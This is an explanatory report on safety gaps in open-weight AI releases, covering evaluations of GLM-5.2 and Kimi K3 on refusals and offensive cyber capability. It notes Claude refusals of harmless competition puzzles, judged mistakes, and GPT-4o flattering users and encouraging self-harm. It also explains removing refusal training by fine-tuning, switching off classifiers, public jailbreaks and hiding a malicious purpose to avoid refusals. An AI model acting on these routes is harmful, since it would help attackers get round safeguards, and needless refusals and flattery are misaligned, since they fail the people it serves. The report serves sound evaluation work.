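# Safety gaps in open-weight AI releases: refusals, missing safety frameworks and what downloading the weights changes

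## What changes when a model's weights can be downloaded

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, and people can use these closed models only through the company's own service. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of leading models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. OpenAI, Meta and Google also offer some open-weight models.

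Most developers who publish a model's weights keep the training data and training code private, and some attach licence conditions, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, describes a range of access, from models nobody outside the company can use to models with weights, data and code all public. On that range, making the weights downloadable matters most for safeguards.

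The developer of an open-weight model often sells access through a public API, an online interface that lets outsiders send requests to a copy the developer hosts. Other cloud companies may also host the model and sell access. Users can instead self-host, which means running the downloaded weights on hardware they own or rent. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it, for instance, drafts legal documents better or handles a minority language.

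Downloadable weights have real advantages. A self-hosted model sends no data back to its developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw a model that a business depends on. Researchers can also study the model's internals, which few developers of closed models allow. But people can use the same freedom to remove a model's protections that a hospital uses to adapt it.

### The protections around a hosted model

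A developer that hosts its own model can protect it in layers, the innermost of which is in the weights. During training, people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. The resulting tendency to refuse is a model-level safeguard, so it comes with any downloaded copy of the weights.

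The other layers are system-level safeguards, which the developer places around the model. Classifiers, separate programs that screen text, check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Monitoring activity across a user's requests can reveal misuse that no single request would. Identity checks and account bans control who gets access. When someone finds a flaw, the developer can patch the one copy that everybody uses.

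CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes a 2026 case in which several of these layers worked together. Anthropic found that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could do this because the requests ran through its own systems.

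None of this makes a closed model safe from misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, note that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers stack the layers because each one leaks. A download takes most of the stack away:

| Safeguard | What happens to it after a download |
|---|---|
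| Refusal training | Comes with the weights, but the user can undo it |
| Input and output classifiers | Optional: the user decides whether to run them |
| Monitoring | Gone: the developer does not see the requests |
| Identity checks and account bans | Gone: there is no account to refuse or close |
| Later patches | Optional: the user can keep the old version |

Refusal training is the only one of the five that users get by default, so it matters much more in an open release than in a closed one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's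 safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous.

A developer can also publish a classifier alongside the weights. Casper and colleagues consider this worthwhile, though they point out that anyone running the model can trivially switch the classifier off. It can help when users have their own reasons to leave it on, such as a bank that offers a chatbot to its customers, but not when someone has downloaded the model to misuse it.

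The developer still monitors its own API and bans users from it, and a third-party host can run checks on its customers. These measures catch careless misuse. They do not cover copies on private machines, and anyone banned from the API can download the weights instead.

### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when their paper appeared. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

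Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues call a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. A determined person can still find a copy that somebody posted elsewhere or kept on a hard drive. Companies that build products on an open-weight model also inherit its weaknesses and may never install the fixes.

A closed model could end up in the same position if someone stole its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they judge that current security may not withstand sophisticated attackers. As long as the weights stay private, the developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it after release and correct course, whereas a developer who publishes the weights has to take nearly all precautions beforehand.

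### What hardware still limits

Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with about 750 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) needs about 1,500 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip built for this kind of work, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights would fill eleven of them. An ordinary desktop computer has far too little memory, and a server with enough is expensive.

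Compression is one way to reduce the hardware needed to run the model. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two halves the memory to about 750 gigabytes, which fits on six H200s with a little room for working memory. The loss in quality can be small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used a one-byte version for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). To check that compression had not significantly degraded the model, CAISI reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks.

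The other option is to rent the hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud-based chips, and a private customer can rent the same class of machine by the hour. For light use, paying per request is cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run of its cyberattack simulation, at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. These estimates use the developers' advertised API prices, not the cost of self-hosting, but they suggest that far more people can afford to run these models than could ever train one.

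Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, keeps a running list of findings called *Open-weight models*. An August 2025 analysis in the list shows that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips catch up with the best AI systems within a year. Hardware requirements therefore keep the largest models away from casual users for a while, but they do little to stop an organisation with a modest budget.

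### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Missing safeguards matter more as open-weight models approach the capabilities of the most advanced models, since they matter little on a model that can do nothing dangerous. While open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, defenders with access to those closed models have time to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities circulate without the same protections.

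In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. To measure the lag, AISI tests an open-weight model, finds the closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their release dates.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, at four difficulty levels, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

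The upper figure comes from tests in which a model has to carry out a long attack on a simulated network by itself. One of these attacks, on a corporate network of about 20 machines, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and which was not at the frontier even then.

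AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The simulations also lack active defenders. A model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill or be bad at long projects, and the results do not show which. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The 2025 figure is based on internal tests, and the new one on two models. AISI also warns against projecting the result forward. In April 2026 the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had recorded, and these tests do not show how soon open-weight models will match them.

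Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models in general capability by an average of four months. It measured capability with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open-weight models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the strictly higher score.

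The actual lag may be even longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune harder for the public tests. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the data can leave out the most capable ones.

AISI's cyber figures indicate that the lag is shrinking. But Epoch AI's general figures lean slightly the other way, as its earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a cyber estimate that put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind. The methods differ too much to infer a trend by comparing the estimates, but all of them put the lag at under a year, and the recent ones put it at about half a year. A lag in months also doesn't measure how much changed in that time, and when the frontier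 moves quickly, models half a year apart can pose very different levels of danger.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Testing an open-weight model's safety requires three narrower questions, because "safe" is too vague to test. Testers can measure what the model refuses as shipped by sending it a fixed set of requests or tasks and counting the refusals. Anyone can check whether the developer has published a risk assessment of that model and a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. It is harder to establish which safeguards remain after the model is modified, because somebody has to alter a copy and test it again.

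GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI sent it. Z.ai had reported no results from its own safeguard tests, so outsiders could not tell from the refusals what the company had checked before release. CAISI also did not test a copy of the model with the refusals removed. It described its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because they covered only what a user can get by prompting it.

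## GLM-5.2: refusals measured through the public API and on downloaded weights

Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on June 13, 2026, and published the weights three days later. The weights came under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*).

Two organisations tested what GLM-5.2 refuses, and their results appear to conflict. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit whose results appeared in August, used Z.ai's public API and reported no refusals. CAISI ran the downloaded weights and found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. One would expect more refusals through the API, because Z.ai can filter requests only there.

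The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. SaferAI gave the model technical exercises to carry out, while CAISI's malicious requests were single questions that stated a bad purpose. CAISI also ran a small set of technical exercises much like SaferAI's, and GLM-5.2 refused none of those either.

### SaferAI's cyber tests through the API

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish a cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in these areas. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argued that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", so the safeguards matter as much as the model.

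The task counts and scores come secondhand from other press accounts, so they deserve less trust than CAISI's figures, which have a published description of the method.

One of SaferAI's two cyber benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from capture-the-flag competitions, in which people break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The model works through a command line and solves a task by submitting the right flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of its answer. Of the 34 tasks SaferAI used, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 each solved 29, and GPT-5.5 solved 31. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any requests, while filters blocked three requests each to Claude and GPT-5.5.

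Three blocked requests are a small difference. An agentic task can involve hundreds of requests, so the share blocked could be tiny. Even if each block occurred in a separate task, only 9% of the 34 tasks would be affected. Chance could also easily produce this gap. If each block were equally likely to affect Claude or GLM-5.2, all three would affect the same model one time in four (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). A filter outside the model blocked the requests, so the blocks don't show whether Claude or GPT-5.5 would have declined.

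*Cybench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported few refusals. Only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined tasks on ethical grounds, sometimes after starting work. Claude 3 Opus abandoned one task just before writing the code for an exploit (a working attack on a flaw) and raised ethical concerns about another after producing a plan. These refusals were arguably mistakes, because solving a competition puzzle harms nobody. A model that never refuses on this benchmark is behaving as most of the models tested in 2024 did.

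SaferAI's other benchmark, CyberGym, is closer to real security work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes it as a test of how well models can find known vulnerabilities. For each task, the model gets the source code of a real program and a description of a flaw that its maintainers have since repaired, and it has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The evaluators run that input on the versions from before and after the repair, and the model succeeds if only the unrepaired version fails.

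SaferAI used 101 CyberGym tasks and varied the token budget, which limits how much the model can read and write before it has to stop:

| Token budget | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 36.6% (37 tasks) | 55.4% (56 tasks) |
| 50 million | 76.2% (77 tasks) | 88.1% (89 tasks) |

GPT-5.5 led at both budgets, but its lead shrank from 19 tasks at the small budget to 12 at the large one. GLM-5.2 with the large budget solved 21 more tasks than GPT-5.5 with the small one. At the API price AISI used for its estimates, 50 million tokens of GLM-5.2 would cost only about $23.

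The software around the model also affects the score. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports a score of 84.8% on the full set of 1,507 tasks for GLM-5.2 inside a system that coordinates several specialised agents. The same system scored 84.0% with the previous model, GLM-5.1. Changing the model made little difference, so Tencent's software probably accounts for much of the result. A score of 36.6% or 76.2% therefore reflects GLM-5.2 with a particular budget and set of tools, and someone with better tools could do more with the same weights.

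On CyberGym, Claude Opus 4.7 refused too often for SaferAI to finish testing it. This is a much bigger difference than three blocked requests, and it is the best evidence in SaferAI's evaluation that GLM-5.2 is unusually permissive. But it does not show that closed models in general refuse more than open-weight ones. GPT-5.5 is closed, and it solved 89 of the 101 tasks with the larger budget, so it can have refused at most 12 outright.

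There is a reasonable argument for GPT-5.5's behaviour. A programmer who wants to know whether an old flaw can still do damage has to reproduce it, and a model that refuses CyberGym tasks can't help with that. Claude's refusals therefore make defenders' work harder. OpenAI can risk being more permissive because it can still monitor its users and ban them, which Z.ai cannot do once someone has downloaded the weights.

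### CAISI's cyber tests on the downloaded weights

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's API or any other company's hosting service. CAISI warns that tests through those services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

CAISI added no filters to GLM-5.2, since a person who self-hosts the model would get none by default. For the safeguard tests, it used the American models, GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus, as the public gets them, including any classifiers their developers had switched on. This is a fair comparison of what a member of the public can get from each model, but it does not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models to refuse more than GLM-5.2, because classifiers may have blocked some of the requests.

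To test openly malicious requests, CAISI wrote 30 single-reply questions about offensive cyber activity, on subjects such as planning attacks, writing exploits and sabotage. CAISI gave each question a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose because many cyber tasks are dual-use, and a model might be wrong to refuse a neutrally worded request.

AI models then graded the replies, and CAISI reports the share they judged "fully compliant". GLM-5.2 fully complied with a low percentage of requests, which CAISI summarises as refusing most of them. However, a reply that answers only half the question is neither fully compliant nor a refusal. CAISI partly accounts for such replies with a second measure, which counts how many relevant keywords from a list for each question appear in the reply. This gives a rough idea of how much detail the model provided.

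CAISI also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its refusals, and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. When it did respond, the jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in its answer. Z.ai evidently trained the model to refuse some cyber requests, and that training resists public jailbreaks reasonably well.

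The result was completely different on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score depends on how far the model gets along a scale of 16 markers, from reaching the flawed code and causing a crash up to running arbitrary code.

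CAISI used ten of these tasks to test refusals. It let each model work for up to 300 messages and counted how many it completed before it refused to continue or a filter blocked it. This count is more informative than a yes-or-no result because a model that stops at the first message provides much less help than one that stops just before the end. GLM-5.2 did not refuse on any of the ten tasks.

CAISI separately ran the full benchmark to measure capability. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the markers, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off to see their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Anyone can use GLM-5.2's full capability, whereas a filter may stop a GPT-5.5 user long before the model reaches 40.7%. The risk of misuse depends more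 on the capability people can actually get than on the maximum, and the closed models' lead in accessible capability is probably smaller.

The model's weakness on long attacks limits the damage for now. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, also describes tests of a self-hosted copy. GLM-5.2 solved three short tasks that required it to exploit a flaw in several steps and change course when its first approach failed. On simulated attacks with many dependent stages, it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but finished none of them. It also finished none of the open-ended searches for vulnerabilities in real software. Irregular places the model in the same range as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though less reliable, and found that it mainly struggles to sustain an attack from start to finish.

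Irregular gives no refusal figures for GLM-5.2. But the model evidently did not keep refusing, because it made progress even on challenges it did not solve, in some cases running its own code on the target or reaching an internal network.

### Biology: research tasks and sensitive questions

By one account, none of the three models in SaferAI's evaluation (GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5) refused the biology research tasks. If so, the press headline, which reported no refusals from GLM-5.2 in either cyber or biology, makes the model look more unusual than it is.

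We also can't tell from a count of zero refusals for all three models whether they behaved well. Much of the work that SaferAI might call dual-use is everyday laboratory science, and a model that refused it would be useless to thousands of biologists. But there may also be some tasks that all three should have refused. To find out, someone with the right training would have to review the tasks and decide which ones a careful model should refuse.

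CAISI's test is more useful here because the models' results differed. CAISI wrote a private set of sensitive biology questions and had AI models grade the replies, as it did for the malicious cyber requests. GLM-5.2 fully complied more often than the American models from Anthropic and OpenAI and gave more relevant detail, but it was more cautious than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Public jailbreaks again had little effect and often made the replies less detailed.

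CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so an answer full of errors could score as high as a correct one. The test shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing to discuss sensitive biology than the American models, but it doesn't measure how much GLM-5.2 would help someone do harm. CAISI again tested the American models with their filters on, so some of the difference may come from classifiers that block biology questions before the models answer them.

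SaferAI's and CAISI's biology results are therefore compatible, because a model can help with laboratory research as readily as its competitors and still answer more of the questions they refuse. CAISI's finding supports the claim that GLM-5.2 has weaker biology safeguards more strongly than the "refused nothing" result does.

### Why stated purpose and agentic form make a difference

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious requests but none of its ten exploit-building tasks. CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with cyber offence when a request is not overtly malicious. This is a serious weakness because users can avoid such refusals by not revealing a criminal purpose.

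A stated purpose would matter because the same technical request may be harmless or harmful. An administrator might need a program that scans a network for routine work, but someone else could use it to prepare an attack on a network they don't own. If the user says they plan to attack a company, the model has a clear reason to decline. Without that statement, the model has to infer the purpose, and a developer that trains it to assume the worst will annoy many honest customers.

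The agentic form of the tasks probably matters too. A single question gives the model the whole request at once, whereas in an agentic task the model reads a file, runs a program, looks at an error message and tries again. Most of these steps look like ordinary debugging, so there may be no single point where the work becomes obviously objectionable. Refusal training that consists mainly of harmful questions and polite refusals might not carry over to this kind of work. The 2024 Cybench results fit this explanation, since the Claude models that refused had sometimes already done part of the job.

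CAISI's tests cannot show whether the stated purpose or the type of task matters more, because they changed both at once. The 30 requests stated a malicious purpose and needed a single answer, while the ten ExploitBench tasks stated no such purpose and took many steps. To separate the effects, CAISI would need to add agentic tasks with a stated malicious purpose and single questions without one. If GLM-5.2 refused the malicious agentic tasks, the stated purpose would matter more. If it attempted them, Z.ai would have a harder problem, because stating a malicious purpose would prompt refusals in conversation but not in agentic tasks.

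The tasks also differed in subject, since ExploitBench covers only flaws in a browser engine and the 30 requests cover several kinds of attack. Some of the difference in refusals might come from what Z.ai included in its refusal training.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gives similar results. It compares developers using mostly question-style tests linked to the European Union's code of practice for AI models. One of these rates replies to requests for offensive cyber help on a scale from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code. Z.ai scored 59.3 overall, close to xAI at 59.6 and ahead of Google at 50.9. Anthropic scored highest at 73.5, and DeepSeek scored only 31.6. The scores also cover manipulation and loss of human control, so they are not refusal rates. But Z.ai looks respectable on question-style tests, and a buyer who saw only its score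 would not guess that GLM-5.2 had refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks.

Evaluators report consistent results on agentic tasks. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code), but AISI easily got past those refusals. AISI mentions no refusals by GLM-5.2 and gives no refusal rate for either model, so the two can be compared only roughly.

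DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals are slightly odd. Defenders routinely reverse engineer malicious software to analyse it, so there is no obvious reason to refuse reverse engineering more readily than attacking a website, which was also among AISI's tasks. Perhaps particular features of the reverse-engineering tasks, such as code that looks like malware, trigger refusals regardless of how dangerous the work is. AISI's description is too brief to confirm this.

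AISI's result adds to SaferAI's and CAISI's because AISI did not run either model through its developer's own API. GLM-5.2 has now complied similarly with agentic cyber tasks on Z.ai's API, on CAISI's servers and in AISI's tests, with different tasks each time. Its successor appears to behave the same way. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 offensive scenarios. A flaw in one evaluator's set-up is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of refusals.

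### How much zero refusals can prove

A model that refuses nothing in a test may still refuse tasks outside it. The more tasks the test includes, the lower the model's true refusal rate is likely to be.

Suppose the model refuses a share *p* of all tasks of a certain kind. The chance that it accepts one task picked at random is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it accepts *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is high, a run without any refusals is very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest refusal rate that remains plausible:

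*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Statisticians call this the one-sided 95% upper bound. For GLM-5.2 it gives the following:

| Test | Run on | Tasks | Refusals | Upper bound on refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, by CAISI | Downloaded weights | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Cybench, by SaferAI | Public API | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| CyberGym, by SaferAI | Public API | 101 | 0 | 3% |

CAISI's ten tasks are thus compatible with a model that refuses a quarter of all such work. That would still be a low rate for dangerous tasks, but "never refused" implies more certainty than ten tasks can support. SaferAI's 101 CyberGym tasks are much stronger evidence. An evaluator would need 299 tasks without a refusal to lower the upper bound on the refusal rate to 1%.

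SaferAI's tasks are not a random sample of offensive cyber requests, so the bound doesn't mean that GLM-5.2 refuses at most 3% of such requests. The Cybench tasks come from competitions, and the CyberGym tasks all involve flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. Neither set represents what criminals ask for. The 3% figure applies only to tasks like those in CyberGym, and GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious questions, which is far above that rate.

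ExploitBench's tasks are also all similar, so if GLM-5.2 accepts one request to exploit a flaw in V8, it will very likely accept the next. Ten nearly identical requests therefore provide less information than ten varied ones. In the extreme case where the model treats them all alike, CAISI has in effect made one observation, for which the upper bound is 95%. The real case presumably lies between this extreme and fully independent responses, but we can't use the formula to work out where.

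ExploitBench has 41 tasks, of which CAISI ran ten. If CAISI picked those ten at random, GLM-5.2 could refuse up to nine of the 41 and still have a better than 5% chance of refusing none of the ten. Running all 41 would remove that uncertainty, but it would not show whether GLM-5.2 refuses tasks outside the benchmark.

A sample of 30 requests also makes results other than zero imprecise. A measured refusal rate near one half would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points in either direction. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused "most" of its malicious requests adequately describes those 30, but it would be a poor basis for ranking two models with similar scores.

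This arithmetic doesn't help much if the test is badly chosen. An evaluator could send a model 10,000 harmless programming questions, count no refusals and obtain an upper bound of 0.03% on the refusal rate. That result would be precise but wouldn't measure safety. It's best to check what the evaluator asked the model to do before looking at the number of tasks.

SaferAI's Cybench figures count filter blocks separately from refusals, whereas CAISI's ExploitBench score treats the two alike. The distinction matters a great deal for a downloaded model, which comes without the filter, but hardly at all for someone using a closed model, because the work stops in both cases.

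### What SaferAI and CAISI did not measure

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API with competition exercises and flaws that had already been repaired, while CAISI tested the downloaded weights with private questions and browser exploits. Neither ran the same tasks on both the API and the weights, so their work doesn't show how much protection the API adds. Any difference between their results could come from the tasks, the access or both.

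Filters around a hosted model can block a request that the model would have answered, but they do not normally make it answer one it would have refused. If GLM-5.2 accepted all 135 of SaferAI's cyber tasks on the API, it would probably accept them on a private server too. By the same reasoning, it would probably answer no more of CAISI's 30 malicious requests on the API than it did when run from the downloaded weights.

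These inferences assume that Z.ai serves the same model it published. This is plausible because CAISI believes the compressed version it tested is the one Z.ai offers its own users. But a developer can add hidden instructions to every API request, which may make a model more cautious or more helpful, and Z.ai could change the hosted model at any time. Comparing the hosted model directly with the downloaded weights would be much better than relying on these inferences.

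SaferAI's result suggests that Z.ai's API had no effective filter for agentic cyber tasks in the summer of 2026. Z.ai either had no classifier for these tasks or had one that let through every task SaferAI sent. Z.ai may have decided that these exercises were legitimate, and for Cybench it would have been right. Outsiders cannot check which tasks the company meant to block, because it had published no safety framework for the model.

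A refusal count also doesn't measure monitoring or account bans. Z.ai could close a customer's account after answering their requests, and those requests would still count as accepted. The count captures much more of the protection on a downloaded copy, because Z.ai can't monitor or ban the people running it.

Neither evaluation measured how often GLM-5.2 refuses reasonable requests, so it is hard to compare with Claude Opus 4.7. The ideal model would refuse CAISI's malicious questions and help a maintainer reproduce a flaw in their own code. GLM-5.2 does both well, but it also helps an attacker who makes the same request as the maintainer. Claude Opus 4.7 refuses more of those attackers but also refuses the maintainer. An evaluator would need matched sets of legitimate and harmful tasks to show which developer has struck the better balance. A downloadable model should probably lean further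 towards caution because its developer cannot correct a mistake later.

The most useful missing test would run SaferAI's 135 tasks on the downloaded weights and CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks through Z.ai's API. It would not be expensive for a laboratory with suitable hardware, because Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitBench are all public. If GLM-5.2 again refused nothing, the API would be adding no visible protection against this kind of work, and Z.ai would have given up little such protection by publishing the weights. If the API blocked some of the tasks, the difference between the API and the weights would give a first estimate of how much protection is lost when users download the model.

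## Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3: outside tests before and after the weights were released

Outsiders have done much of the public testing of Moonshot AI's Kimi models. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month Moonshot released it, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though behind the leading US models. Moonshot later released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation. Yong, Mahajan and colleagues then published one, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026). Both tests came after anyone could download the models, so they could only inform users and perhaps Moonshot's next release.

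Outsiders published a test of Kimi K3 before its weights were released. Moonshot offered the model through its API on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. On July 23, AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't show how K3 handles sensitive biology.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks K3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. The post lists three limitations, none of which concerns misuse.

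### K3's results on exploit building

The two institutes tested K3 on all 41 of ExploitBench's browser-exploit tasks and on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. The exact ExploitBench percentages below come from the institutes' chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models, on average |
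|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (out of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

A score of 32.2% means K3 reached about five of the benchmark's 16 markers on a typical task. GLM-5.2 reached about four and the US models about twelve.

The markers differ greatly in severity, since a browser crash is a nuisance but arbitrary code execution lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks. If the tasks are independent and representative of this kind of work, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 7%. K3 could still help a skilled person with the early stages of an exploit, but this evidence suggests it would rarely finish one of this difficulty alone.

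The institutes don't name the US models behind the 76.2% average, as Shen (2026) also notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The average is well above the best result in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, which was 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. The institutes describe the comparison group as the most recent frontier models, so newer models probably account for most of the increase.

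But the way the institutes ran the benchmark may have changed too, because GLM-5.2's score also rose, from 21.4% to 24.4%. CAISI gave an error of 0.9 percentage points for the earlier figure, so chance alone would not often produce a three-point rise. For that earlier test, CAISI used its own version of the benchmark, a limit of 300 messages per task and a compressed copy of the model. Changing any of these could alter the score, but neither report explains the difference.

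The discrepancy complicates comparisons between K3 and particular closed models. CAISI's earlier assessment scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1%, which makes K3, at 32.2%, look only six points behind. If the newer set-up produces higher scores, the real gap is larger. It is safer to compare K3's score only with the 24.4% and 76.2% in the same chart.

UK AISI and CAISI also placed K3 on a graph of overall cyber capability over time. They used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

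*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so the model succeeds half the time when ability equals difficulty. On the institutes' scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with a 50% chance at some task would have a 91% chance if it were 400 points stronger.

This method works best when a model has attempted many kinds of tasks. The institutes ran only some of their tests on K3 because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't describe. K3's overall estimate is based on ExploitBench alone, so if K3 is unusually weak at browser exploits, the graph makes it look equally weak at everything else. The institutes therefore give K3's estimate a wider margin of error than those of the other models.

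The Decoder suggests a reason why K3 might do worse at exploits than at ordinary programming. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive cyber requests, so training data collected that way would contain few examples of exploit building. This is only a hypothesis. K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had put less effort into training it on exploits, and the institutes' tests can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

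### The Last Ones

The model starts with access to the simulated network, as if somebody had already got in. It has to get through four subnets, or separate sections of the network, to reach the data it is supposed to steal. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the 32 steps as checkpoints that mostly have to be reached in order. In the early steps, the model explores the network and breaks into web applications. It then steals passwords, moves between machines and compromises the system that builds and distributes the company's software.

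Later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so K3's average of 17 steps doesn't mean that it did half the work. That average also includes one attempt, out of ten, in which K3 completed the whole attack, so the other nine averaged around 15 steps.

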